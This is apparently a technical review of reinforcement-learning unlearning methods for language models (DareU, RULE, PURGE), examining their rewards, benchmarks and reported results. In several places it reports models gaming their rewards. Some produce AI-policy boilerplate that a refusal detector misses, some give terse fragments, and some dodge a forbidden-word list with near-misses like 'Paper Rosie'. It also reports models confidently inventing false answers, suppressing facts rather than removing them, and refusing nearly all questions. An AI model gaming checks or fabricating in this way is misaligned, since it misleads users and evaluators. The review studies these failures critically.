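The last part of the reward penalizes the model for drifting away from its old copy. DareU measures this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the old copy gave two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the current model gives each 50 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.51. DareU multiplies it by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the reward, which would lower the −0.59 from the first example to −0.64. This penalty is small compared with the one for attribution, which can be as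 large as 1.

### Learning from answers that are nearly all bad

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already sometimes produces. In DareU the old copy writes the answers, and it changes only after a full pass through the data. With a single pass, the original model therefore writes every answer in the published algorithm, with settings that keep it fairly close to its most likely wording. On TOFU that model reproduces most forget-set answers almost word for word, so most of its answers should get the full penalty, and a score of 0.7 gets the same reward as one of 0.99.

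This can stop learning altogether. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) found this in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*, when they trained Qwen models of several sizes to forget real-world topics. One of their rewards favoured answers that were useful on the broader subject without revealing the target. No run that started from the original seven-billion-parameter model learned from this reward, because almost every sampled answer revealed the target. The same reward worked after a short round of ordinary training made broader answers more common.

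PPO probably handles uniformly bad answers better than GRPO. GRPO compares answers to the same question with each other, so it has no training signal if they all get −1. PPO compares each return with the value function's prediction. Until the value function learns to predict such low returns, even a uniformly bad batch has negative advantages. Training then makes the memorised answers less probable and other answers more probable, whatever they are. The fall in ROUGE-L recall on TOFU suggests that this signal is strong enough.

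### Holding the model to its old behaviour

PPO in DareU uses only questions from the forget set. To protect everything else, Lu, Pan and colleagues add a distillation term, which trains one model to imitate the predictions of another. On retain-set text, they measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's, token by token. The full objective is to maximise

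J(θ) − λ L(θ)

where J is the PPO objective, L is the average divergence on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Training alternates between updates that forget and updates that restore. With λ at 1, ROUGE-L recall on TOFU is 0.385 on the forget set and 0.767 on the retain set. With λ at 3, both are higher, at 0.441 and 0.814. The original model scored 0.901 on the retain set, so even the stronger setting gives up part of what the developer wanted to keep.

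A subtler problem with the distillation term is that it copies the original model, whose training on the forget set may have improved its answers to retain-set questions. For example, if the mathematical solutions in Yoon and colleagues' hypothetical improved the model's reasoning on other people's problems, distillation would preserve the improvement, whereas a retrained model would lack it. Georgiev and colleagues similarly observe that loss can rise on retain-set examples after retraining without the forget set, if those examples resemble ones in the forget set. This hardly matters on TOFU, because the invented authors have little to do with one another, but it would matter for owners whose data overlaps.

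### Invention instead of ignorance

The classifier's probabilities for the different owners add up to 1, and it has no category for text that belongs to nobody. The abstracts have 20 owners, so if the classifier gives the forget-set owner 0.95, the other 19 share the remaining 0.05. Lowering that owner's probability to 0.05 raises the others' combined share to 0.95. An answer therefore scores low only when the classifier attributes it mostly to other owners. Lu, Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the objective as steering the model towards answers more attributable to other owners.

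The consequences depend on what counts as an "owner". On TOFU, a model can do well by saying that Sullivan wrote the kind of book other invented authors write. Among the abstracts, each owner is a whole subject category, so the classifier is in effect a topic detector. A model asked to continue an abstract from the deleted category earns the most reward by switching to another field. A Llama-2 retrained without that category would have no reason to switch, since it knew something about most sciences before fine-tuning. It would probably stay on the subject, which would give it a high attribution score.

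If a company used DareU to delete a real person's date of birth, it would end up with a model that confidently gives a wrong one. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) count this as dishonesty in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They define a model as honest about forgotten material if it acknowledges that it doesn't know and sticks to that when asked again. They consider an invented answer more misleading to users than plain uncertainty. Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it endangered the heart. After a different unlearning method had removed a model's knowledge of the drug, the model made up a description of it.

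The retrained model is also dishonest by this standard, since it made up *The X-Ray of Shadows*. Gu and colleagues want a model that tells the truth about what it knows, while Lu, Pan and colleagues want one that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Lu, Pan and colleagues also argue that refusals reveal who asked for deletion.

That argument holds only if the model guesses when asked about people it has never come across. If a developer first trained the model to admit ignorance about every unfamiliar name, a retrained version would refuse too, and a refusal would no longer single anyone out. The two goals would then largely coincide. DareU could not achieve this in its current form, because its classifier penalises refusals more or less at random. Adding a category for text from no owner might fix that, but it would also let the model score well by refusing everything.

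### Why this might work, and why nobody has proved it

The argument for DareU is that it trains for a low attribution score, which every properly unlearned model should have. But a low score doesn't prove that a model has unlearned the data, because gibberish and reworded facts can also score low.

The gap is smaller in practice because DareU starts from the original model and allows only small changes to it. The original and retrained models share a base model and most of their fine-tuning data. If a developer changes the original just enough to stop it giving one owner's answers, the result may well be a fluent model that guesses, as a retrained model does. Georgiev and colleagues found some support for this with image classifiers. Fine-tuning the original model matched retrained models closely with less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. But they used the retrained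 models' actual outputs as a guide, while DareU only trains the model until its answers no longer point to one owner.

Even a successful imitation may be wrong in a way that is hard to detect from sampled answers. Xu, Qu and colleagues found that a model's predictions were much more spread out for invented facts it had never encountered than for facts it had memorised. A model without Sullivan's biography would spread its guesses over many possible titles. DareU's reward depends on the sampled answer, so a model that always gave the same false title would score as well as one that was properly unsure.

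Lu, Pan and colleagues say they cannot show that de-attribution implies perfect unlearning, and they offer correlations instead. In one test, they masked more and more words in the forget-set answers, and both the attribution score and ROUGE-L recall fell. This confirms that the classifier reacts when an owner's words disappear from a text, but they did not change the model in this test. They also compared nine models and found that those with lower attribution scores generally had lower ROUGE-L recall, with large exceptions. For example, a method called SCRN reduced ROUGE-L recall to 0.292, but its attribution score of 0.743 was as high as the original model's.

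A proof of unlearning would have to cover much more than the model's answers, because the formal definition concerns the whole distribution of possible models and has to hold for any forget set. Georgiev and colleagues think that very large models probably cannot satisfy it in full, and that checking it would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of parameters. For large neural networks, methods with guarantees tend to reduce accuracy a lot or require developers to change how they train the model in the first place. DareU constrains what the model writes in response to questions about the forget set and keeps its other predictions close to those of the original model. Its objective does not constrain the hidden states, so it may suppress the deleted information without erasing it.

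## What DareU removed and what it left

DareU brought Llama-2-7B's answers about invented authors close to those of a model that had never trained on them. On scientific abstracts it got little more than halfway to that point, and a membership test could still pick out the deleted texts almost as easily as before. Lu, Pan and colleagues tested DareU on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning each model for five passes through TOFU and, separately, 15 passes through the 8,000 abstracts. Each forget set had 400 items, covering 20 invented authors in TOFU and one whole subject category among the abstracts. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They made the reference models by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. They averaged most results over three runs with different random seeds.

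The table gives ROUGE-L recall.

| Model and dataset | Questions about | Original | DareU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, TOFU | forget set | 0.908 | 0.407 | 0.381 |
| | retain set | 0.901 | 0.797 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3, TOFU | forget set | 0.848 | 0.465 | 0.375 |
| | retain set | 0.808 | 0.718 | 0.827 |
| Llama-2, abstracts | forget set | 0.825 | 0.456 | 0.172 |
| | retain set | 0.895 | 0.704 | 0.908 |
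| Qwen3, abstracts | forget set | 0.779 | 0.405 | 0.170 |
| | retain set | 0.835 | 0.659 | 0.846 |

The last column is the target. On the TOFU forget set, DareU covered 95 per cent of the distance from the original model to the retrained one with Llama-2 and 81 per cent with Qwen3. It forgot less on the abstracts, where it covered 57 and 61 per cent of the distance, and its losses on the retain set were about twice as large as on TOFU.

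A retain-set score of 0.9 on the abstracts means that the model completes other people's abstracts almost word for word, which few people would want from a product. A drop to 0.7 is a real departure from the retrained model, but nobody measured whether the model writes worse about science, and the drop may not mean that it does.

### The Tug-of-War score

A single number that covers both sides of the trade-off comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, who devised the Tug-of-War score (ToW) for image classifiers. They compared the accuracy of the unlearned model with that of the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and a test set that neither model trained on. Lu, Pan and colleagues put ROUGE-L recall in place of accuracy:

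ToW = (1 − |F − F′|) × (1 − |R − R′|) × (1 − |T − T′|)

F, R and T are the unlearned model's scores on the forget, retain and test sets, and F′, R′ and T′ are the retrained model's. A perfect match gives 1. Gaps in either direction count equally, so forgetting too much lowers the score just as forgetting too little does.

For Llama-2 on TOFU, DareU's gaps are 0.026, 0.120 and 0.016. Subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.974 × 0.880 × 0.984, or 0.84. Lu, Pan and colleagues report 0.816, presumably because they computed the score for each run and then averaged. The test-set score may be above the reference in some runs and below it in others, and these differences cancel when the gaps are computed from averages but not when the product is computed for each run. Qwen3's score on TOFU was 0.797.

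The original Llama-2 has forgotten nothing, yet its ToW score on TOFU is 0.455 because it matches the retrained model on everything except the forget set. This baseline varies between tests and is very high for some forget sets, so a ToW score means little without the original model's score for comparison.

ToW can also give similar scores to failures that a data owner would consider different. Two of the comparison methods on TOFU scored 0.548 and 0.563. One trained the model to answer "I don't know", which left forget-set recall at 0.028. The other only trained the model further on the retain set, which left recall at 0.772.

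### Other methods on the same tests

Lu, Pan and colleagues compared DareU with seven other methods, and the next table gives their main results for Llama-2. Among these methods, gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on an equally large sample of the retain set, and SCRN accounts for the curvature of the loss when deciding how far to move the parameters. "Gibberish" is the percentage of forget-set answers on TOFU that had collapsed, and "membership" is the membership inference score on the abstracts, where 0.5 is chance.

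| Method | ToW, TOFU | Gibberish | Seconds, TOFU | ToW, abstracts | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.455 | 0 | – | 0.342 | 0.911 |
| Fine-tuning on retain set | 0.563 | 0 | 254 | 0.482 | 0.898 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 100 | 31 | 0.439 | 0.652 |
| Gradient difference | 0.614 | 0 | 55 | 0.532 | 0.818 |
| SCRUB | 0.219 | 45 | 257 | 0.511 | 0.026 |
| SCRN | 0.251 | 11 | 540 | 0.312 | 0.580 |
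| "I don't know" | 0.548 | 0 | 254 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.239 | 24 | 137 | 0.528 | 0.777 |
| DareU | 0.816 | 4 | 471 | 0.622 | 0.880 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0 | 1,224 | 1 | 0.580 |

DareU has the best ToW in all four combinations of model and dataset, with a large lead on TOFU. The comparison with NPO slightly favours DareU, however. According to the researchers, NPO used only forget-set examples, so nothing in it protected the retain set, while DareU has a distillation term for that purpose. Some of DareU's lead over NPO may therefore come from the distillation rather than from tracing answers to owners. Combining the same distillation term with a different way of forgetting would help test this. SCRUB comes closest to that combination, since it also pulls the model towards its old behaviour on the retain set. With Qwen3 on TOFU, it reached 0.731 against DareU's 0.797. With Llama-2, its three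 runs varied so much that its average is not very informative.

The researchers tuned each of the other methods by trying four learning rates. They do not seem to have picked DareU's settings to make it look better, because some settings they tried but didn't adopt scored slightly higher. Across all the settings reported for Llama-2 on TOFU, ToW stayed between 0.749 and 0.832. Forget-set recall varied much more, from 0.274 to 0.470, on both sides of the retrained model's 0.381. So the recall of 0.407 in the main results depends partly on having chosen suitable settings.

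About 4 per cent of DareU's answers (16 of 400) were gibberish. The example that Lu, Pan and colleagues print is milder than the strings of repeated words that gradient ascent produces. Asked about the invented geology writer Hinah Ameen, the model gave a grammatical sentence listing books with titles such as "Stuck in Karachi Karst" and "Staircases in Karachi Karst", with erratic capital letters. It is unclear from the printed answer whether the model took Karachi from the question or from the biography it was supposed to forget.

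DareU is slow for an unlearning method because the model has to write out its answers one token at a time. On TOFU it took 471 seconds, which is 15 times as long as gradient ascent and 39 per cent of the time for retraining. It saved more time on the abstracts, where it took 27 minutes and retraining took 2 hours and 11 minutes, but peak memory use rose from 55 to 123 gigabytes. DareU goes through the data once, however many passes the original training made, so it saves more time when that training was longer. The researchers treat training the classifier as a separate step done in advance and leave it out of their analysis of computing requirements.

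### The abstracts

The membership test shows most clearly what DareU left behind. It uses the 40 per cent of a text's tokens that the model finds least likely. If even those are fairly predictable, the model has probably trained on the text. For Llama-2, the score on the abstracts fell from 0.911 to 0.880 after unlearning, while the retrained model scored 0.580. For Qwen3, it fell from 1.000 to 0.9998, against 0.681 for the retrained model. An outsider who could see the model's probabilities would identify the deleted abstracts about as well as before unlearning.

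The way DareU works may explain this. Once one word of an answer changes, the rest takes a different course, and the answer's ROUGE-L recall can fall a long way. The membership test instead goes through the owner's text word by word, giving the model the correct preceding words each time. PPO's clipping also removes any incentive to lower a token's probability below 80 per cent of its starting value. Some tokens must have dropped much further, because updates for one answer also affect others, but the rest of the text could well have stayed nearly as predictable as before.

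A low membership score can also be a problem. SCRUB's score of 0.026 means that the forgotten abstracts were almost always less predictable to the model than unseen ones, so anyone who inverted the test could identify the deleted texts with near certainty.

*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) proposes a variant of ToW that replaces the forget-set gap with the gap in membership inference. Lu, Pan and colleagues did not report it, but their averages allow a rough calculation. For Llama-2 on the abstracts, DareU scores about 0.56 and the original model, without unlearning, scores 0.66. For Qwen3 the scores are 0.55 and 0.67. DareU reduced the membership gap by at most 0.03 and lost nearly 0.2 on the retain set, so by this measure it did worse than no unlearning. The variant comes from work on image classifiers, so its exact values here perhaps deserve little weight,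 but the direction of the difference is clear.

DareU does better on extraction strength, which measures how early in a text the model can finish the rest word for word. A score of 0.1 means that the model needs roughly the first nine tenths before it can reproduce the last tenth exactly. On the forget set, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.013 for Llama-2, close to the retrained model's zero, and from 0.071 to 0.025 for Qwen3. The models therefore mostly stopped copying long endings verbatim. The score also fell on the retain set, from 0.205 to 0.127 for Llama-2, where the retrained model scored 0.198.

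Comparisons of extraction strength with other methods are unreliable. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, SCRUB and NPO each have the same extraction strength on Llama-2 as on Qwen3, to three decimal places, and the spreads between runs also match. Two different models would not produce that by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

Most of the ToW scores for the abstracts are also higher than the reported gaps imply. There is no test set, so the score is the product of two factors. For Llama-2, DareU's gaps are 0.284 and 0.204, which gives 0.716 × 0.796, or 0.57, but Lu, Pan and colleagues report 0.622. The three runs differ too little for averaging to explain this. For Qwen3, the gaps give 0.62, but the reported score is 0.660. Most of the other methods' scores are too high by similar amounts. DareU stays in first place after recalculation, but its lead on this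 dataset appears modest.

Lu, Pan and colleagues point to the length of the abstracts and the size of the dataset to explain why the abstracts were much harder to unlearn. Experiments on image classifiers by Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason, since unlearning methods had to change a model more when it had memorised the forget set more strongly. Fifteen passes through the abstracts would produce stronger memorisation than five passes through TOFU. Llama-2 also received only 6 unlearning updates per batch on the abstracts, compared with 20 on TOFU. More updates might have removed more, but with further harm to performance on the retain set.

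### Forgetting, or satisfying the classifier

DareU trains a model to get low scores from a classifier, so a low score from that classifier is weak evidence. Lu, Pan and colleagues therefore trained three versions of DareU for Llama-2 on TOFU, each against a different classifier, and scored every version with every attribution method, including those it had not trained against. The classifiers were the small language model, one built on sentence embeddings, and WASA, the system of invisible watermark characters. The three versions unlearned about equally well, with ToW scores of 0.816, 0.800 and 0.806 respectively.

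| Attribution score from | Original model | DareU with WASA | DareU with embedding classifier | DareU with language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASA | 0.854 | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| Embedding classifier | 0.820 | 0.481 | 0.450 | 0.423 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.738 | 0.376 | 0.396 | 0.324 |

The last column shows the standard version. The score from its own classifier fell from 0.738 to 0.324, and the score from the embedding classifier fell almost as far, from 0.820 to 0.423. This is decent evidence against the crudest kind of cheating, in which a model finds odd phrases that fool one classifier. But both classifiers learned the same labels from the same texts and both measure resemblance, so they may well miss the same things.

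The watermark works differently, and its score fell only from 0.854 to 0.703. The version that trained against the watermark lowered it to 0.772, a smaller drop than in the two versions that didn't. Perhaps WASA's codes follow the subject of an answer, so an answer that still names the invented author produces that owner's code. In that case a retrained model might score nearly as high, and 0.703 would be fine. Or the model may still be drawing on the deleted biographies. A retrained model's score would help tell these explanations apart, but the researchers don't report one for any of the three methods, although they had the retrained models.

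The reported link between attribution scores and ROUGE-L recall is loose. The rank correlation across the original model, DareU and the seven other methods is about 0.65 (1 would mean an identical order), but this wrongly assumes that lower recall means better forgetting. Ranking the models by how far their recall is from the retrained model's 0.381 lowers the correlation to about 0.17. Neither figure is precise, because there are only nine models.

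The truth ratio, which rises as a model stops favouring true answers over false ones, suggests that DareU suppressed facts rather than removing them. For Llama-2 on TOFU, it was 0.508 in the original model, 0.564 after DareU and 0.669 in the retrained model. DareU moved the model's written answers 95 per cent of the way from the original model to the retrained one, but moved the truth ratio only about a third of the way. For Qwen3, it moved the ratio less than a fifth of the way. The ratio isn't decisive on its own, since gradient ascent pushed it past the retrained model's value by wrecking the model. Still, if a fact remained in the model, one would expect its answers to change much more than its preferences, as they did here.

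Other experiments show that this kind of training can go wrong, though none of them used DareU. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an audit that reads a model's middle layers and checks whether a forgotten author's name is close to surfacing there. They then unlearned TOFU authors while penalising the model for a high audit score. The strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but made the forgotten knowledge easier to revive. After fine-tuning on some of the forgotten authors, models trained without the penalty recovered 28 per cent of the answers about the others, and models trained with the strongest penalty recovered 39 per cent. A separate measure of how deeply the facts had been removed stayed at about 0.75.

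DareU's classifier takes only text as input, which if anything constrains the model less than an audit of its middle layers does. But Song and colleagues added their penalty to an unlearning method that already worked to some extent, and the increase in recovery is not huge, though it is steady across the three penalty strengths.

In a case closer to DareU's, Balbastre and colleagues saw models exploit a classifier that read their answers. When one reward penalised refusals, some models learned to produce boilerplate about AI policy, which the refusal detector missed but an independent judge counted as refusal or evasion. Another reward favoured refusals, and some seven-billion-parameter models satisfied it with terse fragments related to the forbidden topic. Benchmark scores barely reflected such differences. Among the three-billion-parameter models, all four rewards reduced the benchmark's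 measure of remembering, although some models gave useful general answers and others refused nearly everything. Average ROUGE-L recall is the same sort of measure, so an average of 0.407 could result from many kinds of behaviour.

Lu, Pan and colleagues also tested DareU with noise added to the classifier, reducing its accuracy in steps from 88 to 49 per cent. ToW fell only from 0.816 to 0.771, and forget-set recall rose only from 0.407 to 0.440. They conclude that DareU tolerates inaccurate classifiers, and they may be right, because random errors could average out over thousands of answers. But if a classifier that is wrong half the time does nearly as well as a good one, identifying the owner may not matter very much. Most of the original model's answers to forget-set questions receive the full penalty anyway, and penalising them all would make the memorised wording less likely whichever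 owner the classifier named. Training with the same penalty for every answer, whatever its content, would show how much the attribution contributes, but the researchers did not run that control.

### Reworded questions and overlapping data

A model might avoid the forgotten answers only when it gets the exact questions it trained on, so the researchers reworded the forget-set questions. DareU passes this test, with a recall of 0.321 against the retrained model's 0.348. However, the test has little room to detect failure, because the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored only 0.522 on the reworded questions, down from 0.908. The original model's ToW score on them is 0.792, compared with 0.837 for DareU and 0.834 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set. The difference between DareU and plain fine-tuning is well within the variation between runs.

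Overlap between the forget set and the retain set causes more trouble. The researchers added 400 paraphrases of forget-set items to the retain set and reran the TOFU experiment.

| Llama-2, TOFU with paraphrases in the retain set | Forget-set recall | Retain-set recall | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.768 | 0.880 | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuning on retain set | 0.599 | 0.879 | 0.916 |
| DareU | 0.453 | 0.798 | 0.797 |
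| Retrained model | 0.559 | 0.905 | 1 |

The retrained model still answers many of the questions because it learned the facts from the paraphrases. DareU's recall is 0.106 lower, so it removed knowledge that the model should have kept. Plain fine-tuning, the weakest method at forgetting in the main experiment, did much better than DareU, which barely beat doing nothing. Lu, Pan and colleagues describe DareU's performance as unaffected by the overlap because its ToW score is about as high as before, but the score for doing nothing rose from 0.455 to 0.745.

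DareU's objective makes this result likely. When two owners have supplied the same fact, a classifier cannot tell whose text an answer came from, so it will assign some probability to the owner who asked for deletion. The resulting penalty teaches the model to avoid a correct answer that it could legitimately have learned from the other owner. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. All the methods they tested did worse when the forget set and retain set were close together in the model's internal representation. Methods that taught the model new, wrong labels for the forgotten images did worst, probably because the wrong labels spread to similar images in the retain set. Steering answers about one author towards what other authors write is similar to this relabelling.

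This matters because a person's details may appear in several clients' files. The abstracts dataset, whose overlap can be controlled, would have allowed a harder version of this test, but the DareU experiment used only TOFU.

### Deletion in rounds and relearning

Small errors could add up over successive deletion requests. Lu, Pan and colleagues removed the 400 TOFU items in five rounds of 80, or four authors per round. Forget-set recall stayed close to the retrained model's throughout, and performance on the retain set fell only moderately. The size of the forget set also made little difference, with ToW scores of 0.826, 0.816 and 0.812 for 200, 400 and 800 items.

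Deletion in rounds complicates the advice to discard the classifier after unlearning, because the next request needs one too. A developer can keep the old classifier, which was trained on data that the first owner wanted deleted, or train a new one for each request, which takes more compute.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget set and plotted the rise in its recall. DareU's recall rose more slowly than that of gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, but faster than that of the retrained model, which had never seen the biographies. This suggests that DareU left some information about them in the model. Its advantage over the other methods is harder to interpret because the plot shows only the gain from each model's starting recall. Gradient ascent starts at 0.000 and "I don't know" training at 0.028, so both have far more room to rise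 than DareU, which starts at 0.407.

### Hidden states and pretraining data

Lu, Pan and colleagues found what they call evidence of genuine unlearning in the model's answers and the probabilities it gives to words, but they did not test its hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a separate decoder at each layer to write out answers from the hidden states, and finds that the unlearning methods it examines mainly suppress the sensitive knowledge and leave it in those states. If DareU is like them, such a decoder would recover biographies that the model no longer recites. The truth ratio and the relearning curve both make that plausible.

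The experiments also provide little evidence about unlearning what a model learned in its original training. The model learned the forgotten texts through LoRA's small set of added parameters, in a handful of passes over a few thousand items. Facts from pretraining are spread across the whole network and may have come from thousands of documents. As a first step, the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters on TOFU and ran DareU on the result with a single random seed. Forget-set recall fell from 0.932 to 0.288, below the retrained model's 0.341. Retain-set recall fell from 0.926 to 0.793, compared with 0.994 for the retrained model, and test-set recall fell from 0.929 to 0.778, compared with 0.972. The reported ToW score is 0.752, but multiplying one minus each of the three gaps from the retrained model gives 0.61. Leaving out the test set gives a score close to the reported one.

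Even this run unlearned data from fine-tuning. Every comparison above depends on a retrained model, which nobody could afford to produce for real pretraining data. As of early December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a test of DareU.

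## RULE and PURGE: rewarding refusal or silence

DareU needs training data sorted by owner. RULE and PURGE also use reinforcement learning but need only a topic to forget, usually a famous person. RULE rewards a model for refusing questions about that person, and PURGE rewards it for leaving out words connected with them. A developer can therefore use either method on facts from pretraining, whose sources nobody can list. But neither method distinguishes between owners. If two publishers had supplied biographies of the novelist Stephen King and only one withdrew its book, either method would suppress what the model learned from both, which Yoon and colleagues would not call unlearning.

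Both teams tested their methods on Real World Knowledge Unlearning (RWKU), a benchmark for testing whether models can forget celebrities. It contains fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions, and adversarial questions designed to draw out the knowledge. It also tests neighbouring facts that the model should keep, such as who acted in a film of one of King's novels. Most of the scores are ROUGE-L recall. There is no retrained model to compare against, so a lower score on the forgotten person counts as better.

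### RULE: teaching a model where to refuse

In *RULE* (short for "reinforcement unlearning"), Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat forgetting as learning which questions to refuse. The first of the method's two stages, rejection steering, is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals that name the person to be forgotten, such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King". The original model almost never refuses, so without this stage reinforcement learning would have no refusals to reward. However, the fine-tuned model tends to refuse too many questions, including similar ones that it should answer.

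The second stage, refusal boundary optimization, trains the model on questions about the person mixed with boundary questions that it should answer. GPT-4o-mini creates the boundary questions by rewriting each forget-set question to be about another real celebrity. A question about King's first novel might become one about J.K. Rowling's. The training text amounts to 12 per cent of the forget set and 8 per cent of the retain set that the competing methods used. The second stage takes about half an hour per person on four GPUs.

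The reward depends on the kind of question:

- Question about the forgotten person: 0.5 if the answer matches a refusal pattern, plus 0.5 if it names the person.
- Boundary question: 0.5 if the answer is not a refusal, plus 0.5 if its ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's answer is above a threshold.

The points for naming the person are meant to tie the refusal to that person, but they also reward answers that reveal the facts to be forgotten. "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" earns 0.5, the same as a plain "I don't know", and "I'm not sure, but Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" earns the full 1. The refusal check is a list of text patterns. It agreed with human judgement in more than 95 per cent of sampled cases, but it would also count "he didn't have a telephone" as a refusal. The model probably seldom gave answers that exploited the scoring, since its recall on the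 forgotten people fell substantially.

The table shows the main results for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. GRPO and Reinforce++ are two reinforcement-learning algorithms that the researchers tried in the second stage.

| Method | Forgotten person (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
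| NPO with a retain-set penalty | 45.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
| RULE, first stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 | 81.6 |

In the conference abstract, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 17.4 per cent in forget quality and 16.3 per cent in naturalness. These are differences in points, and they come from two versions of RULE. The Reinforce++ version beats SimNPO by 17.5 points on forgetting (17.4 in the abstract), and the GRPO version beats NPO by 16.3 on naturalness. The version that forgets most also loses 23 points on neighbouring facts, about twice as many as SimNPO. The researchers describe RULE as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other method does better on both forgetting and retention. In this table, that is true of both RULE and SimNPO.

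When the researchers replaced the boundary questions with questions from another forgotten person's set, the score for neighbouring facts fell to 23.6. Even with the boundary questions, the second stage lowered that score from 77.4 to 73.7. This may be because the boundary questions teach the model to tell King from Rowling, while the test asks about things connected with King himself.

A language model produces the naturalness score by rating readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Its instructions are to give "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" the highest rating for helpfulness and "I don't know" the lowest. RULE trains for refusals that name the person, so part of its lead comes from these instructions. But RULE also leads by a wide margin on truthfulness, where NPO's garbled answers score badly.

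The results also held on a benchmark for making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Recall of the text fell from 58.4 to 0 and correct answers about it from 63.9 to 0.9, with no loss on the material to be kept. The evidence from a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, is weaker, because the scores for the original model and all the competing methods are identical to those for Llama-3 and were probably copied.

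### PURGE: a list of forbidden words

PURGE rewards forgetting using a check that a short program can run. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) first ask the model questions about the person it should forget. GPT-4 then picks out the names, titles and places in the answers that are specific to that person, and the researchers check the list by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive entries. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of these entries and 0 otherwise.

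Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then scores each answer against the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers avoid the words on the list. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two clean answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight mention *Carrie*, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no training signal. Balbastre and colleagues ran into this problem with the larger Qwen models, and with PURGE's word lists, sampling 32 answers instead of eight did not solve it.

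Zaradoukas and colleagues offer a guarantee about leakage, the probability p that an answer contains a listed item. If η is the size of a training step and ε is PPO's clipping limit, then after T updates

p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × p_0

so leakage shrinks towards zero. A second version assumes that training keeps mixing in some of the original model's behaviour. In the long run it guarantees only that leakage ends up no higher than the original model's, which a model that had forgotten nothing would also satisfy. The researchers use this version to explain why leakage never disappears in their experiments.

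Even the stronger bound guarantees little in practice. With the learning rate of 0.00001 and the clipping limit of 0.2 that Balbastre and colleagues used, 1,500 updates would lower the bound only to 99.7 per cent of the starting leakage. The proof also assumes that each update makes every forbidden answer less likely by at least the factor 1 − ηε. Clipping does not ensure this, and when all eight answers in a group are bad, the update does nothing to make them less likely.

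The guarantee about usefulness has a firmer mathematical basis. For any score between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most √(KL/2) after training, where KL is the divergence between the new model and the original. The researchers measured a divergence of about 0.05, which limits the drop in average score to 0.16. This limit is loose and applies only if the divergence is equally small on the questions the model should still answer. Their figure appears to come from training, which used only questions about the person to be forgotten.

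They tested PURGE on Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.484 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

The adversarial questions come in nine kinds, including role play, multiple choice and questions partly in Spanish. PURGE lowered recall on eight of the nine, and the "12 per cent" gain in robustness that the researchers report is the fall in recall from 0.601 to 0.481. NPO lowered recall nearly twice as much, but it did more damage to neighbouring knowledge and needed 22 times as much text per person. Instructing the model to answer as if it had never known about the person did almost as well as PURGE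 on the adversarial questions, at 0.484, but not on the plain ones.

PURGE had little effect on TOFU, which has a retrained model for comparison. The truth ratio rose from 0.475 to 0.484, compared with 0.627 for the retrained model.

The printed examples show how a model can satisfy a word list. Asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, the original model answers "Paper Roses" and the PURGE model answers "Paper Rosie". The adversarial score also varied with the list. When the researchers had other language models pick the entries for Stephen King, it ranged from 0.397 with DeepSeek R1 to 0.558 with GPT-5. They call this stable, but the range seems too wide for that.

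With the same kind of list, model size can greatly change the result. Balbastre and colleagues had an independent language model judge answers to questions held out of training. After a short warm-up on broader answers, the typical 1.5-billion-parameter model refused or avoided 99 per cent of the questions. The typical seven-billion-parameter model did so for only 18 per cent, and half of its answers still revealed something specific about the person.

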